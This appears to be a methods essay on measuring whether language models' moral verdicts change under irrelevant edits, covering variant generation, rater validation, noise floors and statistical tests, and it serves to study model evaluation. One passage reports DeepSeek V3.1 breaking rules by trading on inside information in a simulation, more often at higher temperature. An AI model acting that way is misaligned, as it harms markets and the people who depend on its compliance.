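Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings need more repairs than this, even apart from the changed answer labels. They asked for "clear and neutral language" as well as a new point of view, so a retelling could lose the narrator's anger or regret. In one published example, a narrator's "ex" had given them a gaming chair and told them to keep it after the break-up. In the retelling, the ex is "their partner", and the quoted passage no longer mentions the break-up. That could matter in a dispute over who should have the chair. They acknowledge that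 such rewrites can subtly change morally relevant details, such as how much agency a person seems to have and how prominent their intentions are. Their point-of-view flips are therefore hard to interpret as pure inconsistency.

### How Shaw and colleagues filtered their distractors

Shaw and colleagues wanted to know whether emotional but irrelevant material would affect a model's moral choices. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, which they called moral distractors. Each set contained ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative items.

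The texts came from a database of first-person stories that people had rated for emotional tone. The researchers manually removed extreme stories, such as those about a death in the family, because bereavement could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed stories that had a moral lesson or changed tone partway through. The remaining stories described things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They also excluded images of people, animals and extreme subjects such as a nuclear explosion.

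They then rewrote the texts in the second person to match the scenarios, and in one of their three experiments they put each text before a scenario, with the word "Later" in between. This was meant to separate the two events, but it also implies that both happened to the same person, so a model may connect them. For example, after a text about an untidy roommate, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included the suggestion that the user might be in a bad mood and that this might influence their decision. This connected the text to what the user would probably do rather than to what they should do.

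The neutral texts help with the objection from conversation, since they also add material that seems to need a reason for being there. In clear-cut cases, the largest average effect of negative texts was over 30% compared with no text, but a little over 10% compared with neutral texts. The comparison with neutral texts seems fairer to me.

A bigger weakness is that Shaw and colleagues describe reviewing the distractors on their own, not with each scenario. That experiment had 30 distractors and 1,367 scenarios, or about 41,000 combinations, so a distractor that was irrelevant to most scenarios could have been relevant to a few. They concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and say they can't guarantee it for all purposes.

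### A validation protocol

The procedure below adapts the one Liga and colleagues used for their phrases. They set their rule for keeping pairs before collecting ratings, and required at least four of the five annotators to agree. They kept 227 of 242 pairs.

1. For each pair, write down the edit and one sentence explaining why it shouldn't affect the verdict *in this case*. Name the principle behind the explanation.
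2. Recruit at least five raters with varied backgrounds who haven't seen any model's answers. Mix in some must-change pairs, and don't tell the raters which pairs are which. Exclude raters who see no difference in the must-change pairs.
3. Show the raters one version and ask what they infer about power, risk, the relationship and the reliability of the account. Then show them the other version and ask whether any of this has changed.
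4. Ask separately whether the intended edit should affect the verdict.
5. Keep a pair only if at least four of five raters infer no other difference and at least four of five say that the edit shouldn't matter. Drop the rest.
6. Report how many pairs you dropped and why. Don't drop any more after seeing the models' verdicts.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate questions because a pair can fail in two ways. Here are some invented ratings for the day-off case:

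| Edit | Raters who infer another difference | Raters who say the edit shouldn't matter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma becomes Laura | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Keep |
| Golf becomes tennis | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Keep |
| Emma becomes Mohammed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Drop |
| Notice on Wednesday instead of Thursday | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Drop |

The pair is still valid if raters split evenly on whether the manager acted wrongly but agree that the name is irrelevant. Such a pair may be especially useful because models change their verdicts more often on difficult cases.

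Five raters will miss some hidden differences. If each rater independently overlooks a difference 30% of the time, a flawed pair has about a 3% chance of passing the first half of step 5. If each overlooks it half the time, the chance is 19%. For subtle edits, more raters or a stricter rule would help.

Language models can do some of the screening first. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two models checked edits to reviews against human labels. They rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the good ones. Losing good edits may be acceptable when new ones are easy to write, as long as people still rate the remaining pairs.

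Dropping contested pairs limits the test to edits whose irrelevance is fairly obvious. A tester can instead keep the contested pairs in a separate set and report their flip rate too, without counting those flips as errors.

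## Can language models write the variant cases?

A tester who discards doubtful pairs has to write more than the test needs. One person could write a few dozen variants of the day-off case in an afternoon, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva needed about 32,000 for their forum stories. In studies of this size, a language model, called the generator, writes the variants. Most machine-written variants are usable, but the faulty ones can still distort the results because they may be about as common as the flips the tester is trying to measure.

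### From source case to usable pair

The tester gives the generator a source case and an edit instruction. In one instruction, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a version of the story with exactly one morally irrelevant detail changed, such as the weather, the time of day, a colour or a minor hobby. The generator had to keep relationships, intentions and outcomes unchanged, stay within the 10% limit on changes, and return the new story without comment.

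A generator could follow this instruction and still spoil the pair. In the day-off case, it might change "On Thursday evening" to "On Thursday morning". This changes the time of day but also gives Emma more notice, which the tester had marked as a feature of unclear relevance.

A simple program can then compare the two texts word by word, reject an edit that exceeds the limit, and confirm that the question and answer labels haven't changed. It can't check whether the changed words matter morally.

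*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a more ambitious check of source cases. A language model extracts dilemmas from a longer text and translates the competing duties into logical statements. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, can then show that two duties conflict as the model has written them, but not that the model translated the story correctly.

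People then audit a sample of the variants, and the tester excludes or repairs the faulty ones. If the same fault keeps appearing, the tester should correct the instruction and regenerate all the variants of that type, because removing only the faulty texts in the sample would leave similar ones in the rest of the test.

Excluding cases can also change what the test covers. Sharma and colleagues told GPT-4o to reply "shift not logical" if a conflict would no longer make sense with the genders changed. The rule is sensible, but it removes some of the conflicts in which gender matters most, so testers who use such a rule should report how many cases it removed.

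### What the audits found

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the variants and report that 94% of the 100 audited texts passed all checks. But at least one of the two reviewers marked an unintended change in 26 of the 100. The reviewers must have passed most of these 26 anyway, presumably because the changes seemed minor. The defect rate is therefore 6% or 26%, depending on whether a minor unintended change counts as a defect.

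The sample was also small. If 6 of 100 texts are faulty, the rate among all the variants could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Every sampled text kept the core conflict, but 3% of the 32,000 variants, or nearly 1,000, could still have lost it. If the sample was spread evenly over the eleven types of edit, it contained only about nine texts of each type.

Crowdworkers read 100 of Sharma and colleagues' gender rewrites, gave them high marks for naturalness and coherence, and found 97.2% internally consistent. However, each worker saw a single rewritten post without the original, so a post could have received full marks even if GPT-4o had changed the facts, as long as the story stayed coherent.

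The researchers also checked 50 rewrites themselves. The crowdworkers' majority answer matched the intended gender in 88% of cases, both for the narrator and for the other person. The text itself expressed the intended gender in 92% of cases for the narrator and in all cases for the other person, so some of the mismatches were the workers' mistakes, and the defect rate on this measure is closer to 8% than to 12%.

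One rule in the rewriting instruction could create a different kind of defect. If a swap would make a man pregnant, GPT-4o had to give the pregnancy to the woman in the couple and adjust the rest of the story. In the instruction's example, a male narrator's pregnant wife says she is exhausted, and his sister tells her to stop complaining. After the swap, the narrator is a pregnant woman whose brother tells her to stop complaining. This changes the narrator from a bystander to the target of the insult, which could reasonably affect a verdict on how the narrator responded. An audit that checks only naturalness, consistency and gender would pass this rewrite.

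### How much faulty variants could matter

Suppose a share *d* of the pairs is faulty. Let *f* be the flip rate among sound pairs and *g* the flip rate among faulty ones. The measured flip rate *F* is a weighted average of the two:

$$F = (1-d)f + dg, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{F - dg}{1-d}$$

The table gives *f*, the rate the tester wants to know, for three values of *g*. A value of 25% is about the flip rate van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for their point-of-view retellings, and 50% is a little below the rate for stories in which a model had first blamed no one.

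| Measured flip rate | Faulty pairs | *f* if faulty pairs never flip | *f* if 25% of them flip | *f* if 50% of them flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 12% | 5.7% | 2.3% | Not possible |
| 10% | 6% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 12% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

The entry "not possible" means the faulty pairs alone would have produced more flips than the tester measured. With a measured flip rate of 5% and 12% of pairs faulty, the faulty pairs would explain every flip if only 42% of them flipped. A defect rate that sounds low can therefore account for much of a low flip rate, but it matters less when the measured flip rate is high.

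An edit that changes too much will probably add verdict flips, while one that fails to make the intended change will hide them. If a rewrite leaves the narrator's gender as it was, the two versions are nearly identical, so the model is unlikely to change its verdict. In a must-change pair, the same failure would make a model look insensitive when it was right to give the same verdict twice.

Random mistakes by the generator should produce flips in both directions, so they can't easily explain why the flips in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to favour women. The generator's mistakes could explain that tendency only if they differed systematically between cases about men and cases about women.

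A tester can estimate how faulty pairs affect the flip rate by having raters audit flipped and unflipped pairs without telling them which are which. Suppose the measured flip rate is 10%, and raters find faults in 20% of the flipped pairs and 5% of the unflipped ones. Then 6.5% of all pairs are faulty, and the flip rate among the sound pairs is about 8.6% (0.08 / 0.935). The tester can report both rates instead of quietly dropping pairs after seeing the verdicts.

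### Templates and causal graphs

Another way to prevent unintended edits is to have the generator write only fragments of a case. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built a set of dilemmas called OffTheRails in this way. They began with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, and varied three features of it:

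- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the person causes the harm or fails to prevent it

GPT-4 filled in the action, the harm, the good outcome and the other possible causes. Software then combined these fragments into sentences with a fixed form. Each scenario had eight versions because three features varied, with two options each, so 50 scenarios produced 400 cases.

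In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will improve its facilities but deprive residents of it for a while. In one version, the residents will keep their park if Noor doesn't renovate it, while in another they will lose it anyway "because of a city mandate for construction". The rest of the text is identical, so nobody has to check it for accidental changes.

GPT-4 had more trouble with means and side effects. It couldn't reliably tell them apart when it wrote both versions in one response, so Fränken and colleagues requested each version separately and had people supervise this stage. The software could then produce the other variations without further supervision. Because two separately written versions might differ in how bad the harm is, the researchers asked 80 people to rate the harms and benefits in 10 of the scenarios. They found no credible difference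 in the ratings between the means and side-effect versions. This check is more informative than a general rating of quality because it tests for a difference that could have affected the verdicts.

A template can still contain a confound, which then appears in every scenario. In one version, Noor causes the harm by renovating the park herself, while in the other she fails to prevent it by not stopping a colleague who renovates the park. The second version therefore adds another person who is arguably more to blame. Fränken and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their further experiment with 100 people didn't find the expected difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. They also note that readers may assume someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would blur the contrast between avoidable and unavoidable harm.

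A drawback of the fixed wording is that the means version explicitly describes the harm as coming "as a means to" the improvement, so a model could respond to that phrase without following the causal structure.

### A grid of a thousand cases

Templates make cases uniform, but a tester may also want them to cover many kinds of moral problem. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, created a set of 1,000 cases called MORPH-1K by crossing types of moral concern with areas of life. The types come from moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns under five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, which makes ten poles. The researchers used each pole alone and paired it with every pole of the other foundations, giving 50 combinations.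 They crossed these with four areas of life (personal, professional, societal and relations with outsiders) to make a grid of 200 cells.

Claude Opus 4.6 derived 52 themes from a dictionary that scores over 3,000 words by their association with each foundation. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 short cases from combinations of these themes. Software used the same dictionary to reject 318 of them (7.0%) because they contained too few moral words or because the words didn't fit the intended foundation. The researchers took about five of the remaining cases per cell, preferring those with the highest scores. Four cells, mostly involving sanctity, had too few acceptable cases to fill their quota.

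This method ensures broad coverage, but choosing cases with high scores favours those with a lot of moral vocabulary. One published case concerns Anika Patel, whose family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency instead. The case ends by stating that she must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation in itself, or whether loyalty can mean revising inherited roles. Kilov's earlier work criticised short cases for being "pre-highlighted" in this way.

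To make noisy versions, Kilov and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to keep the existing wording and add morally irrelevant details. They accepted the result only if the ratio of moral to non-moral words had fallen. GPT-5.4 then added a feature that might matter morally in another case but supposedly not in this one. Two experts reviewed 30 of the noisy cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

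In Anika's case, most of the additions are sounds, such as a ticking clock and creaking chairs. But the noisy version also mentions that she "works as a nurse", which could well matter in a dispute about who should care for elderly relatives. Anika may be the person best able to provide the care, or she may already spend all day caring for other people. The dictionary check can't catch this sort of problem because it only counts words. (The paper describes the check for the first edit but not for the second.) The two experts may have caught similar problems, but they reviewed only 3% of the cases.

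### Risks from the generator itself

A generator may tidy up the prose while making the edit. Sharma and colleagues published a post in which a man complains that his boyfriend drops used contact lenses around the house. The original has a lower-case "i" and a missing "an". GPT-4o corrected both in all three gender-swapped versions, and in one it also joined two sentences. These corrections are tiny, but they make the narrator seem a slightly more careful writer, so the versions differ from the original in more than gender. A tester can control for this by having the generator lightly rewrite the source case too, without changing its content, and then comparing the two rewritten texts.

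A generator's writing style could matter more if the generator is also one of the models under test. Some research has found that models favour their own text, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept Gemini 2.5 Flash out of the models they tested for this reason. If the same generator wrote both cases in a pair, a general preference for its style may largely cancel out. This preference is a bigger concern when a person wrote the source case and a model wrote the follow-up.

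Results from the two generated sets are mildly reassuring about testing a model on cases it wrote. GPT-4 judged its own OffTheRails cases, but Claude 2.1 showed a similar pattern of judgements on them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the eight models tested on MORPH-1K, which asks models to list the morally relevant features of a case. GPT-5.4's lists changed more between the clean and noisy versions than those of five other models, so writing the cases gave it no obvious advantage, though the scores of different models aren't strictly comparable. It is still safer to leave the model that generated the cases out of the test.

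Generators may also reuse the same few plots. The MORPH-1K prompt included a warning to GPT-5.4 not to keep writing about grocery stores or grandmothers, and a request for names from many cultures. To avoid bias, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used three generators (o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet) to write 600 dilemmas. A tester who uses several generators and records which one wrote each case can also check whether flip rates depend on the generator. Starting from stories written by people, as the two forum studies did, gives more varied source cases, but only of the kinds that people post on that forum.

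The hardest risk to detect arises when the instructions ask the generator to choose an irrelevant detail to vary. The test then partly measures whether other models' judgments of relevance match the generator's. If the generator varies a detail that is actually relevant, the test will count justified changes in a model's answer as errors. If it always varies something obviously irrelevant, such as the weather, the test will be too easy. People who audit the variants may notice the first problem but are less likely to notice the second, since each pair will look fine on its own.

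The tester can avoid this by choosing the feature and both of its values, and leaving only the wording to the generator. Some edits, such as changing the name Emma to Laura, can be made with find-and-replace alone.

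## When is a changed verdict more than sampling noise?

Even with a flawless pair, the verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Software samples a model's tokens at random, so the model may answer "wrong" about the ward manager on one run and "not wrong" on the next, given the same case. A tester who runs each version only once can't distinguish this variation from a response to the nurse's new name.

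### How often chance flips a verdict

Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability *p* each time, independently of its other answers. Two runs then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), because either run can be the one that answers "wrong". At *p* = 0.9, the verdict will change on an average of 18% of pairs even if the edit between the two cases has no effect. The figure is about 2% at *p* = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 50% at *p* = 0.5.

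If the edit does change the verdict rate, from *p* in the original case to *q* in the follow-up case, the chance of a flip is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). For rates of 0.9 and 0.7, this is 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%.

Most of that 34% is still noise. Two runs of the source case would disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the follow-up case 42% of the time, which averages 30%. The other four points come from the edit, and they equal the square of the difference between the rates:

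$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}_{\text{average noise}} + (p-q)^2$$

The flip rate increases with the square of the shift, so small shifts barely change it. A shift of 20 percentage points adds four points to the flip rate, but a shift of five points adds only a quarter of a point.

A raw flip rate doesn't show whether the edit caused the flips. If a model calls an act wrong in half of its samples on both versions of a case, its verdict flips on half of all pairs even though the edit has no effect. If the edit instead lowers that share from 100% to 80%, the verdict flips on only 20% of pairs, but the edit causes all of those flips.

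### Measuring the noise floor

The easiest way to account for sampling noise is to run the unedited prompt again and count how often the verdict changes. That rate is the *noise floor*, and the flip rate for edited prompts minus the noise floor is the *excess flip rate*. If 15% of verdicts change when a name is swapped and 11% change when the unedited prompt is rerun, the excess flip rate is four percentage points.

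The follow-up cases are worth rerunning too, because the excess otherwise depends on which version is the source. If the verdict rate rises from 0.7 in the source case to 0.9 in the follow-up, the flip rate is 34% and the source case's noise floor is 42%, so the excess appears to be −8 percentage points. If the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 instead, the excess appears to be +16 points. Averaging the noise floors of both versions gives an excess of 4 points in either direction.

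The tester also has to count noise in the same way as flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report noise floors of 4–13%, depending on the model, which are the shares of stories where three runs didn't all agree. But they counted a flip when a single verdict on the edited story differed from the most common of three verdicts on the original. These measures can be far apart. For a model that gives one of two verdicts 95% of the time:

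- three runs fail to agree 14.3% of the time
- two runs disagree 9.5% of the time
- one run differs from the most common of three others 5.7% of the time

With two possible verdicts, the three-run figure is 1.5 to 3 times the comparable one, so a flip rate below such a noise floor may still be higher than chance would produce.

### Comparing verdict rates

Rerunning each case once shows roughly how often verdicts change by chance across the whole test, but reveals little about any single pair. For this reason, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) argues that testers should compare the whole distribution of outputs for each prompt instead of single outputs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) does this for free text. Its method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, then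 calculates how far the distribution has shifted and whether chance could explain the shift.

With only two verdicts, the distribution is just the verdict rate. If a tester runs each version *n* times, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rates is roughly

$$(p-q) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If a model gives a particular verdict in 90% of runs on one version of a case and 70% on the other, 20 runs of each version give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4 to +44 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. With 100 runs of each, the interval is 9 to 31 points.

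Taking the most common verdict of a few runs does little to reduce sampling noise when the model's verdicts are closely split. If a model gives one verdict 60% of the time, the majority of three runs matches that verdict only 65% of the time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs were enough to reach 95%. But that study measured refusals of harmful requests, and its average probably includes many prompts on which the model hardly varied.

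### Testing the direction of flips

McNemar's test checks whether an edit pushes verdicts towards one side. It uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the verdict changed. If the edit doesn't push either way, the changes should split about evenly between the two directions, like fair coin tosses.

The two models in the earlier example about promises both flipped on 15 of 100 pairs:

| | "Wrong" to "not wrong" | "Not wrong" to "wrong" | McNemar *p*-value |
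|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| Second model | 8 | 7 | 1.00 |

For the first model, the chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768, or about 1.8%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 3.5%. A split of 8 to 7 is the most even split possible with 15 flips.

A tester who ignored the pairing would have missed the first model's shift. A test that treats its 72 and 63 "wrong" verdicts as coming from two unrelated groups gives a *p*-value of about 0.17. The cases differ greatly in how bad the conduct is, and pairing removes this variation from the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation data noise, and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which appears when a model answers the same question twice. It finds that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller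 than an unpaired test can.

The direction of flips can reveal a bias even when their number barely exceeds the noise floor. Suppose an edit lowers the rate of "wrong" verdicts from 0.97 to 0.93 in each of 1,000 pairs. The expected number of flips is 96, while rerunning each version unchanged would produce an average of 94, so the excess is negligible. But 68 of the 96 expected flips go towards "not wrong" and 28 towards "wrong". If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

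The gender study by Sharma and colleagues had a similar result. They also ran 150 stories five times in each gender version, and 90–93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its majority verdict for the same story and version, which implies that any two runs would disagree on roughly 10–20% of stories. Changing the gender flipped 10.7% of the model's verdicts, no more than reruns alone might have produced, but 73% of those flips favoured women. The flips were not fully independent because each story contributed to several comparisons, but this could hardly explain such a large imbalance.

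The direction test is fair only if the tester treats both versions alike. Suppose the model answers "wrong" in 90% of runs on every source and follow-up case. If the tester compares one follow-up run with the majority verdict from three source runs, 79% of the flips will be from "wrong" to "not wrong", even though the edit has no effect. The majority verdict is "wrong" 97% of the time and a single run only 90% of the time, so the model looks more lenient on the follow-up case. Using the same number of runs for each version removes this bias.

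### Variants that share a scenario

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester writes ten variants of each of 50 cases, the 500 pairs contain much less information than 500 separate cases would, because the verdict on a morally borderline case may flip under most of its variants and the verdict on a clear case under none.

Mixed-effects logistic regression takes this into account. In its simplest form, the model is

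$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{ij} + u_i$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of "wrong" for version *j* of case *i*, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 for an edited version and 0 for the original. The term $u_i$ is the case's own tendency to attract the verdict "wrong", and $\beta_1$ is the effect of the edit across all cases. If $\beta_1$ is −0.5, the edit multiplies the odds of "wrong" by about 0.61. The verdict rate then falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in a fairly clear case, and from 0.50 to 0.38 in an evenly balanced one.

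Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to the four versions of each story, with separate terms for the two people's genders and their combination. The regression gives each story its own baseline but assumes that the edit has the same effect on the log-odds in every story. A tester who doubts this can add a term that lets the effect vary by story.

A simpler option is to keep the usual estimates and calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for related answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test that asked many questions about each passage. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested for self-interest with 30 questions, each worded in six ways, and treated the 180 versions as 30 independent units. He also cites Messing's finding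 that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

Repeated runs need the same care, because a hundred runs of the day-off case give a precise verdict rate for that case but still test only one case.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A study that tries eleven types of edit on four models makes 44 comparisons. If no edit has any effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will have a *p*-value below 0.05.

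Holm's procedure deals with this by sorting the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the *k*th smallest *p*-value with 0.05*k*/*m* and accepts every result up to the last one that passes, so that on average no more than 5% of accepted results should be false alarms.

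For example, if five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.035 and 0.20, two are significant under Holm's procedure and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The first model's result on promises, with a *p*-value of 0.035, would be significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Either correction works only if the tester includes every comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies the correction to all comparisons, not just those a user might want to report.

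### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle the matter

At temperature 0, software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should in theory produce the same answer. In practice, a hosted model's answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

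The answers differ because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions, so an answer may depend on how busy the server was. When the researchers rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the new software took at least 60% longer in a separate speed test.

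Random drift between runs is unlikely to change a one-word verdict unless the possible verdicts are almost equally probable. The risk is greater when a model reasons at length first, since *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) finds that small differences compound over tokens and turns. Some models also don't let users choose the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes of GPT-5.

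Even if a model gave the same verdict every time, a more serious problem would remain, because a fixed answer doesn't show how close the model was to giving the other one. A tiny shift in the probability of a verdict counts as a flip if it crosses 50%, while a much larger shift that stops short of 50% goes unnoticed. Recording only the most common verdict has the same problem.

Miller gives an example in which temperature 0 also distorts the average. If the rates at which a model gives a particular verdict are spread evenly across cases from one third to one, the average rate is 67%. At temperature 0, the model gives that verdict in 75% of cases, because every rate above one half becomes 100% and every rate below it becomes 0%. He advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

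Libert and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.1 in a simulation that tempts a model to trade on inside information. At temperature 0, it broke the rules in 5.3% of 300 runs, so its behaviour varied even at that setting. At temperature 0.6, it broke them in 53.3% of runs. A single run at temperature 0 would probably have suggested that the model was safe.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

A model may flip often for different reasons. The three invented models below all have a flip rate of 50%. The noise floor is an average over reruns of both versions.

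| Kind | Rate of "wrong", source → follow-up | Noise floor | Excess flip rate | Flips towards "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecision | 0.5 → 0.5 in every pair | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Random inconsistency | 0.9 → 0.5 in half the pairs, 0.5 → 0.9 in the rest | 34% | 16 points | 50% |
| Systematic bias | 0.9 → 0.5 in every pair | 34% | 16 points | 90% |

*Indecision* means that the model's verdict is close to a coin toss before anyone edits the case, and the edit makes no difference.

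In *random inconsistency*, the edit does change the model's verdict rates, but not in any consistent direction. A new wording might make one manager look worse and another look better. McNemar's test misses this because the flips cancel out, so the tester has to look for an excess flip rate or for differences between verdict rates that are too large to be sampling noise. (Libert and colleagues subtract the expected sampling noise when they score stability across rewordings.)

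*Systematic bias* shifts verdicts mostly in one direction, as when a model judges people more leniently under one set of names. With enough pairs, McNemar's test can detect even a small bias that the excess flip rate may not reveal.

Real models can combine all three. Sampling noise is greatest in cases where the verdicts split close to 50/50, and a slight bias can also change the majority verdict in those cases.

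### How many pairs and runs are enough?

Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for comparing two versions of a case. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ in the verdict rate at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + F_0/K)}{\delta^2}$$

independent pairs. Here *K* is the number of runs per version, $F_0$ is the noise floor averaged over both versions, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true shift from one pair to another. Suppose the noise floor is 20%, the shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester wants to detect an average shift of three points:

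| Runs per version | Pairs needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,832 | 3,664 |
| 5 | 437 | 4,370 |
| 20 | 175 | 7,000 |

Running each version repeatedly greatly reduces the number of pairs that people have to write and validate, but it increases the total number of runs. Beyond a certain point, more repeats help little because they can't reduce the variation between pairs. Five runs per version would be a reasonable choice here if validation were the main expense.

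A tester can also narrow confidence intervals without adding runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this by using disagreements between runs of the same task. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model, its method gave narrower intervals than an even spread of runs in 15 of 16 comparisons, with a median reduction of 31%.

Small tests are most misleading when they find no change. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change the results can't rule out. If the average shift is −1 point with a 95% interval from −4 to +2, the study can rule out a fall of more than about four points, but it hasn't shown that the edit has no effect. He also recommends a null test, comparing two samples from the same unedited prompts as if they came from different conditions. The average difference should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

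### What a study should report

At a minimum, readers need:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and any reasoning setting
- the number of source cases, the number of variants per case and the number of runs per version
- the verdict rates for both versions, and the number of flips in each direction
- the noise floor for both versions, counted in the same way as the flip rate
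- the excess flip rate and the difference in verdict rates, with confidence intervals that allow for variants sharing a case
- the number of comparisons, including those that found nothing, and the method of correcting for them
- the smallest shift that the study had a good chance of detecting

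## Do verdicts survive rewording and reordering?

Models usually keep the same verdict after a small edit to the story, but they are much less likely to do so when the question or the answer labels change. Some models choose between two options mainly by their order or letter labels. The evidence comes from models released by April 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Small edits and changes of narrator

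Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the best evidence on wording. They collected 2,939 stories about conflicts posted on Reddit between January and March 2025 and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. Each model, run at a temperature of 0.4, judged every original story three times and each of its eleven edited versions once, which produced 129,156 usable judgements of edited stories.

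The last column below estimates how often the verdict would have changed without any edit. Each estimate is the researchers' noise floor for that model (3.9% for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude, 9.8% for Qwen and 13.4% for DeepSeek) divided by 1.5 to 3, because those floors count disagreement among three runs.

| Model | Small edits | Change of narrator | Persuasion cues | Comparable noise (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
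| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 1–3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 2–4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 3–7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 4–9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 3–6% |

The small edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, had little effect. Verdicts flipped in 7.5% of cases, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as mostly noise because it lies within the 4–13% range of rerun disagreement. This is plausible for DeepSeek, but not for GPT-4.1, which changed its verdict more often than expected even from the uncorrected noise figure. Across the four models, noise probably explains between 40% and 75% of the flips. Some of the remaining two to five percentage points may come from faulty edits, which the audit of the rewrites also found.

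The 24.3% flip rate for changes of narrator is far too high to be noise, but the narrator may not be the main cause. The figure averages two kinds of retelling, both with new answer labels. One put the story in the third person and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept it in the first person, removed the references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and it changed 21.3%. The narrator stayed the same in the second kind, so most of the instability seems to come from the new wording, question and labels. The switch to the third person may have added only about six points.

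### Persuasion cues

The other six edits added a sentence meant to influence the verdict. Three made the narrator look worse by expressing guilt, reporting that others disapproved, or admitting to similar past behaviour. The other three made the narrator look better by denying wrongdoing, reporting that others approved, or saying that the other person had a history of such behaviour.

When the cues against the narrator changed whether a model blamed the narrator, 76% of the changes were towards blame, as intended. The most effective cue, a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

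The cues in the narrator's favour were less reliable, and 60% of the changes they caused were also towards blame. When narrators said they had done nothing wrong, models blamed them alone 1.9 points more often.

In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. He ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her, and three of the four models said that no one was at fault. An edited version replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then blamed him alone, and Claude called him "paternalistic". His conduct was the same in both versions, although the edit also removed his doubts.

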